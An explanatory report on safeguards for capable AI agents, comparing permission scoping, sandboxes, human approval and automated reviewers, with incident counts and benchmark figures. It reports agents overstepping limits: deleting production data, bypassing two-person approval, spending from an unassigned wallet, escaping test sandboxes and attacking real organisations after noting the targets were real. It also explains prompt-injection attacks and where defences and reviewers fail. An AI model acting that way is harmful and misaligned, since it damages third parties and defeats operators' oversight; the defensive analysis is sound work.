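# Permissions, testing, liability and human review as safeguards for capable AI models, and when human review becomes a formality

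## What can go wrong with a capable model, and what safeguards surround it?

Safeguards for AI models are the technical limits, checks and legal duties that reduce the harm a model does once an organisation deploys it. They matter most where a model's output takes effect with little further human effort. This happens when the model takes actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending money, and when it recommends or decides something about a person, such as whether they get a benefit, a loan, an insurance policy or a job interview.

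### Agents that act and systems that decide

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by taking actions through software tools. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in its post *trustworthy agents* that an agent differs from a chatbot by working in a loop in which it plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats. Agents already work where mistakes cost money. All major US banks use them in functions including payments and wealth management, according to a Reuters report carried by Business Standard, *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026).

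Capable models often fail in mundane ways. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 publicly reported incidents, describes a coding agent from the company Cursor that was doing a routine job on a test system. It used an access token issued for managing web domains, which also allowed it to delete live data. In about nine seconds it erased the production database and backups of a company called PocketOS. Researchers at Texas A&M University rebuilt 108 reported agent incidents offline and reproduced the original damage in 96 of them, in some cases only after switching to older or weaker models or adjusting the set-up (HeadTopics, *本番DB削除、単位違いの送金……AIエージェントの“やらかし”108件の再現性をテスト*). In 62 cases there was no attacker, and the models had overlooked ordinary traps such as a production database shared with the tests, a file path that led to the live system,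 or a payment amount in the wrong unit.

When a system makes decisions about people, the harm usually lies in the judgement itself, and at high volume even a small error rate affects many people. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) work through a proposal to run face recognition on cameras in Indian railway stations. With about 22 million passengers a day, one false match per thousand would produce about 22,000 false alerts daily, each of which a person would need to check. They also cite a survey from the state of Jharkhand, where every food-ration transaction required a biometric check with no fallback, and households went without rations they were entitled to.

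The same model could be used either to advise or to act. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that a model that only scores a loan applicant raises different legal questions and risks than an agent that turns the applicant down and records the refusal itself.

Four roles recur in either setting. When a bank buys a model to handle loan applications, the company that built the model is the provider. The bank is the operator (called the "deployer" in EU law) because it puts the model to use and decides what the model may do. A loan officer who examines a proposed refusal and has the power to change it is the reviewer, and the applicant is the affected person. One person can hold several roles. For example, a programmer working with a coding agent is both its user and its reviewer, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes this double role as a burden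 in itself.

The person affected by an agent's actions may have no role in the system. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that removed a stranger from a waiting list while trying out a booking service. When asked to undo this, it reported that it could not restore the person's place. In another of their cases, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve changes. It then took a cloud service in mainland China offline for roughly thirteen hours, affecting people who had never dealt with the agent.

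### Why a better model is not automatically a safer one

A more capable model generally makes fewer mistakes on a given task, but operators and users respond by giving it harder tasks and watching it less.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some idea of how much people relax their oversight of a more capable agent. Between August and December 2025, the success rate of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, doubled on its own staff's most challenging tasks, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. New users let the agent run with fully automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had completed 750 sessions. Among outside customers who build on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87% of tool calls (single uses of a software tool) on the simplest tasks and 67% on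 highly complex ones. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users, which suggests to Anthropic that they have moved from approving each step to monitoring the whole. That may well be right for programming, but interruption only helps when the action is slow enough to interrupt and the person watching can see that something is wrong.

A better-behaved model can pose more risk overall. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview as apparently the best-aligned model the company had released, meaning that its conduct best matched its makers' intentions. Yet it rates the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The model was better at working around restrictions, and people used it with more autonomy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells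 Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes Anthropic's comparison with mountaineering, in which a careful, seasoned guide might put clients in greater danger than a careless novice, because few clients follow a novice onto the hardest routes.

The errors that remain are also harder to see, partly because agent runs are long. For *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), human annotators labelled every step of 2,620 real agent runs as correct or incorrect. A wrong step made the next one roughly 11 to 14 times likelier to be wrong. Most errors late in a failed run therefore follow from earlier ones, and a reviewer who looks only at the last step will miss the original mistake. Training may also make errors harder to see. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which concerns AI systems that carry out safety research, argues that when people train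 a model on their own judgements, its surviving errors will resemble the ones people fail to spot. The paper does not measure this effect, but it should hold wherever human approval is the training signal.

In 152 of their 695 cases, Wang and colleagues found an error that nobody noticed before it affected later actions or other people. Most of these (114) happened with a person involved at every step, and the faulty output typically looked like a correct one. Such counts cover incidents that reached the press, so they don't show how common each failure is. The consultancy Deloitte delivered an A$440,000 report to the Australian government with invented references and a made-up court quotation, which an outside academic found after publication. Agents' unauthorised actions can also stay hidden for months. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* reports that during a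 test in June 2026, an OpenAI model paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet nobody had given it. The company identified the incident in September.

As machines become able to do more, the people overseeing them lose the skills and awareness they need to notice problems and step in. Mitchell and colleagues cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called this an irony of automation.

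A capable model can still be worth using despite these risks. Wang and colleagues' main finding is that how much a person can see, stop and undo depends heavily on how the operator sets up the system. The same model doing the same task can therefore fail harmlessly in one organisation and cause damage in another.

### Safeguards before, during and after an action

The earliest safeguard is the permission setting, a rule enforced by software outside the model about which actions the model may take, with which data and on which systems. An agent with no payment credentials cannot send a payment, whatever mistakes it makes. Several US banks tightened such rules in 2026 after OpenAI's test agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Standard reports that banks now restrict agents' credentials, limit how long agents can keep working and prevent them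 from accessing passwords.

Behavioural tests are also done before a model acts. They measure what it does in set situations, so that the operator can correct it, confine it or decide not to use it. These tests can cover only some of what an agent might do. Mitchell and colleagues explain that agents are meant to find their own way through a task, so testers cannot list every sequence of actions in advance, and that testing long sequences costs far more than testing single answers.

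Human review is a person's examination of a single action or decision at the moment of action, with power to change it. A loan officer might read an applicant's file, while a person supervising an agent often gets a permission prompt, which asks them to approve one action before it runs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls this real-time oversight and separates it from systemic oversight, in which developers watch a system's behaviour over many cases and redesign or retrain it. Real-time review is expensive. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece in The Business Times by an executive of the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent. Such costs give operators a continuing reason to shorten each review. If they shorten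 it too much, it becomes token review, which is formally in place but catches few of the errors it is meant to catch.

Afterwards, an affected person may have a challenge right, which is a legal right to an explanation, a human review or an appeal. The person can use it only if they learn that something happened, and the stranger who dropped off the waiting list might never have known.

Liability, the duty to pay for harm, is the last safeguard to be enforced. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) reports that California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, in which some 700 agents allegedly took part. The prospect of liability matters much earlier, because an operator who expects to pay has a reason to narrow permissions and test properly. Darapaneni and colleagues take the standard economic view that liability should fall on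 the party that can reduce expected harm at the lowest cost, and that when several parties could each reduce it, exempting one gives that party less reason to take precautions. They think present law fits AI systems badly because it exposes the supervisor who approved the last step but not the designer of the faulty component that caused the error.

### How much harm gets through

An arrangement is safer if it leaves less expected harm, meaning the expected number of harmful outcomes over some period multiplied by their average severity. Gaube and colleagues likewise judge human oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, not by whether a reviewer is present. Darapaneni and colleagues offer a similar formula, which multiplies the probability of failure, the value exposed, the scope of what the system may change without a human, and the number of further steps before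 anyone catches the failure. They present it as an uncalibrated conceptual model. It shows that an operator can reduce expected harm without changing the model's error rate.

For comparing safeguards it helps to follow their order in time:

expected harm = actions × share harmful × share permitted × share missed by review × share left uncorrected × cost of each

Suppose an agent or a decision system takes 10,000 actions a month. The shares below are invented.

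| Stage | Assumed share | Harmful actions remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The model proposes an action | 0.5% are harmful | 50 |
| Permission settings | block 80% | 10 |
| Human review | catches half | 5 |
| Challenges by affected people | reverse a fifth | 4 |

If each harmful action costs €2,000, the expected harm is €8,000 a month, compared with €100,000 without safeguards. Testing and liability have no row in the table. Testing lets the operator estimate the 0.5% figure and may help lower it before launch. Liability rules determine who pays for the four harmful actions that remain, and the prospect of paying affects every share above them in the table.

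Because the terms multiply, halving any one of them halves the total. This also makes a safeguard that has stopped working easy to overlook. If review in this example became a formality and caught nothing, eight harmful actions would get through instead of four, even though the staff and written procedure hadn't changed.

The chain also shows how a more capable model can lead to more harm. Say a better model halves the harmful share to 0.25%, but the operator responds by giving it four times the work and wider access, so that permissions block only 60% of harmful actions. Its errors are also subtler, and reviewers catch a quarter of those that reach them. The model then takes 100 harmful actions, of which 40 get past the permissions, 30 get past review and 24 get past the challenges. That is six times as many as before, even though the model errs half as often. If the work, access and review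 had stayed the same, two would have got through.

Multiplying the shares is valid only if each one is measured on the harmful actions that earlier layers let through, because a second safeguard adds little if it stops the same errors as the first. Suppose reviewers catch 25 of all 50 harmful actions in a trial. If most of those 25 are crude errors that permissions would have blocked anyway, reviewers may recognise only two of the ten that reach them. Eight then remain after review, rather than the five that multiplication gives.

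The last term, cost, also combines very different errors. Anthropic estimates that 80% of the tool calls it sampled from customers came from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% had a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% were irreversible. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic could not see everything its customers had built around the model. Even so, at that rate a million actions would include 8,000 that no challenge can reverse, and a single deleted database may do more harm than all the minor errors in a month.

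Safeguards can also do harm, which the chain leaves out. Gaube and colleagues note that human overseers sometimes introduce errors and biases. If the reviewers in the example wrongly rejected just 1% of the 9,950 harmless actions, they would block about a hundred of them to catch five bad ones. Whether that is worth it depends on what a wrongly delayed payment costs compared with a wrongly sent one.

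## How much do narrow permissions reduce the harm a model can do?

The usual principle for setting permissions is least privilege, which means giving each part of a system only the rights it needs to do its job. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out this principle in 1975.

Few organisations closely limit permissions to what each task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub, 99.8% of which had more access than they needed. Excess access is riskier with an agent, because an agent that meets an obstacle may try any other access it can find. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error partway through a task and began searching settings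 files for other access tokens, which could have belonged to a different job.

### What an operator can narrow

Take an agent that reports on a company's cloud-computing bills. An operator could limit it like this:

| What to limit | A narrow setting for this agent |
|---|---|
| Reading and writing | It can read invoices but not change them |
| Tools and commands | It has a billing query and a report writer, and no general command line |
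| Network destinations | It can reach the billing system and nothing else |
| Credentials | Its access key works only for billing and expires after an hour |
| Spending | It has no means of payment (an agent that buys things would get a cap per purchase and per month) |
| Test and live systems | It tries new queries on a copy of the data, using a separate key |
| Undo | It saves each report as a new version and cannot delete old ones |

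A sandbox combines several of these limits. It is an isolated computing environment that holds nothing valuable and has no open connection to the outside, so an agent can run commands in it freely.

Each limit blocks only the kind of action it was written for. A spending cap on the agent's own account would not have stopped the OpenAI model that paid from a cryptocurrency wallet nobody had given it. Undoing an agent's actions fails if the agent can also reach the backups, as the agent at PocketOS could.

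Operators can also set permissions more finely than by tool. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes which tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, and which arguments (details of a call, such as the recipient or amount) the agent may use. An operator can also limit how much data a tool returns to the model and how much authority the agent passes to a second agent.

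In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tried to measure how much finer limits help. The test used 600 office tasks from an invented company with six departments. Each task was labelled with the permissions it needed out of a possible 15, and the riskiest permissions had three times the weight of the safest. Compared with giving an agent all 15 permissions, setting limits by department reduced the weighted exposure by 27.9%. The reduction rose to 84.4% when a small model also predicted from each task's description which permissions it needed.

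But in 21% of the test tasks, the small model withheld a permission the task needed, about twice the 10% that Noyan had set in advance as the most a business could accept. His 84.4% figure also counts those wrongly withheld permissions as exposure removed. Exposure is only a rough guide to harm, since most unused permissions would never have hurt anyone.

### One request, followed through the rules

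Inside Anthropic, Claude was asked, as a coding agent, to set up read-only billing access. It tried to grant a role with full administrative control over the whole cloud account, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most permission prompts with automatic checks, would handle such a request in stages. If the agent starts by reading files to see how the company manages access, the rules allow it immediately, because reading and searching change nothing. They also allow it to edit a settings file inside the project folder, because a programmer can restore the earlier text from version control.

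Granting a role takes effect outside that folder, so an automated reviewer compares the action with what the user asked for. In Anthropic's case, the reviewer blocked the grant because full control was far more than read-only access. The reviewer gives the agent a reason for each refusal, and the agent can then look for a narrower role or ask the user. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops and returns to asking a person.

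An allow-rule the user wrote earlier takes effect before the reviewer does, so a rule broad enough to cover the command could let it through with no check.

This block depended on a second model's judgement, but a fixed rule allowing the agent to grant only the billing-viewer role could have produced the same result. Better still, the company could give the agent a credential that cannot create administrators. The cloud provider's system would then reject the request even if the agent and its reviewer both approved it.

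### Why outside limits hold, and what they let through

An agent can make bad choices because it misreads a request, takes more initiative than the user wanted, or obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or email (prompt injection). A fixed limit works the same way in all three cases because it does not depend on the model's reasoning.

Operators cannot count on a model to choose narrow permissions for itself. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports on an evaluation of ten leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, that found substantial over-privilege, meaning more access than the tasks required.

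Harm is much harder to prevent when it uses access that the task does need. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The rent is going up from 1,100 to 1,200, so the agent has to change a standing payment. An attacker who plants text in the notice can ask the agent to redirect a different standing payment to the attacker's account. Both changes use the same tool, so a rule that mentions only tools must allow both or neither.

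The operator can stop this attack by narrowing the rule to cover only the rent payment. The agent could still misread the new rent as 12,000 and pay that amount without exceeding its permissions. A rule that also fixed the amount would prevent this, but somebody would first have to get the amount from the notice, which is most of the agent's job. For a task like this, narrow permissions prevent some failures but not the main one, paying the wrong amount.

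Limits on tools also don't prevent an agent from making false statements. If planted text leads an agent to write a misleading summary, the agent has made no forbidden tool call, and the harm occurs when a person acts on the summary.

### Separating untrusted text from the power to act

Researchers have built systems that automatically apply least privilege to each task. Most of the evidence on these systems comes from AgentDojo, a set of 97 everyday tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work, with malicious instructions planted in some of the material the agent reads.

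*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) places a list of rules between the agent and its tools. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that a colleague has emailed. At first the rules permit only a search for that email. In it, the colleague asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's own chat account, so a model proposes new rules that let the agent read messages and post to that account. Ordinary software then checks whether a proposed change widens or narrows what the agent may do. Narrowing takes effect automatically, but widening needs approval. If one of the messages contains an order to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the software blocks the call because no rule permits it.

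Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded on the AgentDojo benchmark from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on a second benchmark from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many tasks as before on both. These figures assume a careless user who approves every request for wider access. When a person reviewed the rules properly, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo. Only 6% of rule changes needed approval, so the burden was small.

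The protection still depends on the quality of the rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that people make mistakes when they write them, and that planted text might persuade the model that updates them to relax the restrictions. Progent's check on changes that widen permissions guards against the second problem, as long as whoever approves the changes reads them.

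CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, keeps the planning model away from untrusted text. If a user asks it to send an employee a summary of meeting notes, one model sees only that request and writes a program for the whole job. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and summarises them. An instruction hidden in the notes can affect the summary but cannot add a step to the program. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL also labels each piece of data with its source and who may read it, so that a rule can stop private data from going to the wrong person.

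The separation can break down when agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. The first agent received data containing a planted instruction and correctly treated it as data, but then pasted it into its request to another agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

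Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. Averaged across five models, attacks on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channels. Without protection, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive attacks have succeeded against every leading model.

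CaMeL also reduced the share of tasks completed on a benchmark of industrial tasks, by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most of the losses occurred because the program must be written before the data is seen, so the agent cannot add a step that the data turns out to require.

A low attack success rate can also make a defence look better than it is, because an attack fails whenever the agent ignores the planted text, even if the defence would have allowed the harmful action. For *Ajar*, Sharma and colleagues therefore tested directly whether each defence would allow thousands of actions that AgentDojo's tasks did not need. They weighted each action by how much damage it could do, from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible transfer of money. The results below use the newer model Claude Sonnet 5 to write the rules or plans. AC4A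 is another system that writes a set of permissions for each task. The first and last rows are included for comparison, and the last uses AgentDojo's own answer key.

| Defence | Unneeded access left open (weighted) | Planted attacks it would permit | Change in ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of permitted tools, any arguments | 35.5% | 99 of 609 | not measured |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 46 of 609 | −35.1 points |
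| Progent | 10.3% | 34 of 609 | none |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 16 of 609 | −21.6 points |
| Exact list of tools and arguments | 0.2% | 1 of 609 | not measured |

Progent does well here because it permits about as much as CaMeL without reducing the number of tasks completed. Counting every step of a task lowers its figure to 3.4%, because Progent tightens its rules as it goes along. On the rent task, however, it would have permitted 0, 0.01 and 12,000 as well as the correct new amount. CaMeL refused all four, including the correct one.

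Peters-Gill and colleagues found that stronger models tend to lose less useful work under CaMeL, and they expect this to make CaMeL more practical over time. The *Ajar* results give some reason to doubt this, because CaMeL reduced useful work by 21.6 points when Sonnet 5 did the planning and the work, but by only 4.1 points when the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 did both.

An operator can get much of the protection far more simply by having a model pick the relevant tools from the task description before the agent starts. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reanalysed AgentDojo runs that used this filter and found that 6.5% of attacks succeeded, compared with 40.2% when the system only marked untrusted text as untrusted. The agent completed as many ordinary tasks as it did with no defence. However, Shi and colleagues found that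 the filter reduced the agent's useful work more than Progent did. Like any list of tools, the filter also cannot distinguish the rent payment from a payment to the attacker.

Nearly all of these numbers concern planted instructions, but 62 of the 108 incidents that the Texas A&M researchers rebuilt had no attacker. Narrow permissions should also help in those cases, because a limit blocks a deletion whatever prompted it. The benchmarks do not measure how much they help.

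### How permissions widen in use

The experiments keep each defence switched on. In practice, people loosen permissions when they get in the way.

Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) without asking. Few of these rules were narrow. About 5% of users allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts a programming language such as Python. A Python program can delete files or send data as easily as a shell command can, and Anthropic considers the two kinds of rule essentially equivalent. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

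About 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Some of those sessions may have run inside a sandbox, where turning off the prompts is reasonable, but Anthropic does not count them separately. Auto mode now suspends the broadest allow-rules while it runs, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the reviewer.

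Narrow permissions take work to set up and maintain. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but demanding to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. CaMeL also takes work to set up. Its planner has to write the program before seeing any tool's output, so Peters-Gill and colleagues first had to document what every tool returns. Operators can avoid such work by granting wide access in advance, but this increases the risk. If they grant little access, they have to interrupt users with requests for more. According to Anthropic, the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely.

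A stricter setting can give less protection if people find it annoying and turn it off. Suppose one setting blocks 95% of harmful actions, but people turn it off in a quarter of sessions. If harmful actions are equally common in all sessions, it blocks about 71% overall. A looser setting that blocks 80% and stays on would block more.

For this reason, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends that researchers report wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users alongside the attacks a permission system prevents. Operators could also report the share of work done with the permission system switched off. People probably switch it off most often for long, complicated jobs, where an agent has the most opportunities to do damage.

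### Boundaries that nobody had tested

A limit can also be missing even if nobody loosened it. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its test agents had reached Hugging Face by escaping a sealed environment through an unknown software flaw, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs a Claude model had broken into real systems, belonging to a total of three outside organisations.

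In these tests, a model has to break into fictional companies on a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment. Neither company had noticed, and the models could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment.

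In four runs, a fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it wrote at some point in its reasoning that the target was real, but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public library of code. The software was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. An unreleased research model broke into an application belonging to a third organisation, and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. When Anthropic published its report, it had been able to contact two of the organisations, and neither had detected anything.

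So far this account comes from Anthropic itself, though the company has since agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to investigate.

The false statement about internet access may have done more harm than saying nothing, because it gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Mythos 5 first worked out that its plan would be a real attack if the internet was real, but then argued itself back to the view that it was all part of the exercise. In a follow-up, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic conceded that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks its test partners to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as descriptions of the environment.

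It also asks them to check before every evaluation that the environment is closed, and to have the model itself try to get out under close human supervision. Anthropic searched its internal sandboxes and found more faults that models had used, although none had led to a break-in elsewhere. The company now blocks all outgoing traffic on its computing clusters by default, so a forgotten setting leaves a connection closed instead of open.

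A test of the boundary would have caught the fault at Irregular, and an operator can run a similar one on an ordinary business agent. The operator tries a forbidden payment or a blocked connection from inside the agent's environment, using the agent's own credentials, and confirms that it fails. The operator needs to repeat the test whenever the configuration changes. Such a test would not have prevented every incident that summer. When Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions online, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had given it internet access on purpose.

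## Who should approve a model's actions, a person or another model?

Some actions are right in one situation and wrong in another, so a fixed limit cannot settle them in advance. Deleting old branches of code is routine if they belong to the user, but does real damage if a colleague is still working on one. An operator who lets an agent delete branches has to decide who checks each deletion. Coding agents offer four arrangements:

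| Arrangement | What the person approves | Who checks each action |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt for every action | Each command or edit before it runs | The person |
| Plan approval | A written plan before the work starts | Depends on the setting the person then picks |
| Automated action reviewer | Only what the reviewer hands back | A second model |
| No check | Nothing | Nobody |

A user who approves a plan agrees to the direction of the work but doesn't review each action. In Claude Code's plan mode, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the agent explores the project and writes a plan, and normally cannot edit the code until the user approves the plan. The user then chooses whether the work runs under the automated reviewer or with a prompt for each edit. Plan approval alone might not have stopped Claude from requesting full control of a cloud account, because a plan to "set up read-only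 billing access" would have looked fine.

Some users let agents act without checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and 80 involved actions that went through automatically. The users accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* advises against skipping checks outside isolated environments.

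In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated reviewer the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. It has since become the default for interactive sessions on every plan.

### How the automated reviewer decides

Anthropic gives the example of a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked some by matching a pattern in their names, and issued a command to delete them. Auto mode would handle this as follows:

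1. Claude Code checks the user's own rules, which can also block an action (a deny rule) or force a prompt (an ask rule). Suppose that none applies here.
2. The agent lists the branches, which needs no review.
3. Claude Code sends the delete command to the reviewer, which makes a quick yes-or-no judgement with instructions to err towards blocking. If the reviewer finds no problem, the command runs.
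4. If the quick judgement is to block, the reviewer considers the command again and reasons it through. It goes through the block rules, the exceptions to them, and what the user asked for. The request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine, so the reviewer blocks the command.
5. The agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After repeated blocks the decision goes back to the user, and auto mode resumes if the user approves the action. In an unattended run with nobody to ask, the action does not run.

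With the second look, the reviewer blocks fewer harmless actions but also lets more dangerous ones through. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the quick judgement alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped what the user wanted, adding the second look raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true figure for the two stages together could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

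The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, and removes the output because it may contain an attacker's instructions. This also removes some facts the reviewer could use. If the agent tries to cancel a job called "abc123", the reviewer cannot check whether that name came from the cluster's records or the agent made it up.

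In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified a command as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the code's shared history.

Users can also set limits in conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the reviewer blocks attempts to send code to the server until the user lifts the ban. The reviewer finds the ban by rereading the conversation at each check, so the ban can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long session, whereas a deny rule would stay in force. To clear a block, the user has to name the dangerous detail, such as the branch whose history the agent may overwrite. The approval normally covers one action.

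### Testers and reviewer on the same commands

Anthropic compared auto mode with people in a study published in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

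Of the 1,053 commands, testers blocked 143 (13.6%) and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat throughout the session.

Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
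|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If an operator had both a person and a model check commands, and either could block one, they would stop 943 of the 1,053. Adding the person would raise the catch rate from 89.0% with the model alone to 89.6%.

The gain is small partly because people and auto mode tend to miss the same commands. Testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% (6 of 116) of those it missed. If their errors had been unrelated to auto mode's, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116.

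Those few extra catches take a person many hours. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is dangerous and a person spends five seconds on each prompt. At the rates in the study, the person would spend some 240 hours answering about 175,000 prompts for every dangerous command they caught that the reviewer had missed. A more attentive person would add far more catches, and one who caught half of the reviewer's misses would raise the total caught to about 94.5%.

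The study also casts doubt on handing decisions back to the user after repeated blocks, because testers approved 85% of the commands that auto mode blocked as dangerous. A user might check more carefully when Claude Code stops after three refusals than during a stream of routine prompts, but the study did not test this.

### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if people let the agent run for longer, and it ran the comparison on its own reviewer. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command wiped it, which probably made them less careful than a programmer at work. Knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Even so, neither effect easily explains a gap of 75 percentage points.

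More seriously, Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode blocked in the study. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic measured the 0.4% false-alarm rate earlier, on a different sample. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas real agents often do damage with commands that look ordinary.

The day after Anthropic published the results, the software developer Simon Willison accepted on his weblog that constant prompts do not lead to safe behaviour. But he pointed out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that the mode resists planted instructions.

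No outside group appears to have repeated the experiment, but a survey of about 200 developers is consistent with its findings. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 62% were very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands, but those who knew of more incidents did not approve actions more carefully. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm were, if anything, less careful with approvals than the others. The survey relied on developers' own accounts, so it doesn't measure what share of unsafe actions they catch.

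### Why people reject plans but approve commands

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier account, and takes this as a sign that many people click without reading. But a high approval rate is weak evidence on its own, because most commands are harmless. If one prompt in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99%. The planted commands are much better evidence of inattention.

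Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they evidently read them. Many rejections are probably requests for a different design rather than signs that the user found something dangerous, because the option to reject keeps Claude planning and lets the user say what to change. Anthropic did not plant a dangerous step in a plan to see whether users would notice it.

Plans probably get more attention because a plan comes up once, in ordinary language, while prompts may come up dozens of times in a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites earlier research that found people pay less attention to security warnings after repeated exposure.

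A reviewer also often can't tell from a command what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that in 31 of its 290 reports, the approval prompt gave too little information for a proper decision. Approving a routine-looking command such as "python3 setup.py" lets the agent run any code in that file, so even an attentive person would have to open the file before deciding.

### Harm in real sessions

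Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. From May to June 2026, it collected Claude Code sessions flagged by its safety monitoring from accounts that let the company use their data. A model then graded each session on how severe any harm was, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database.

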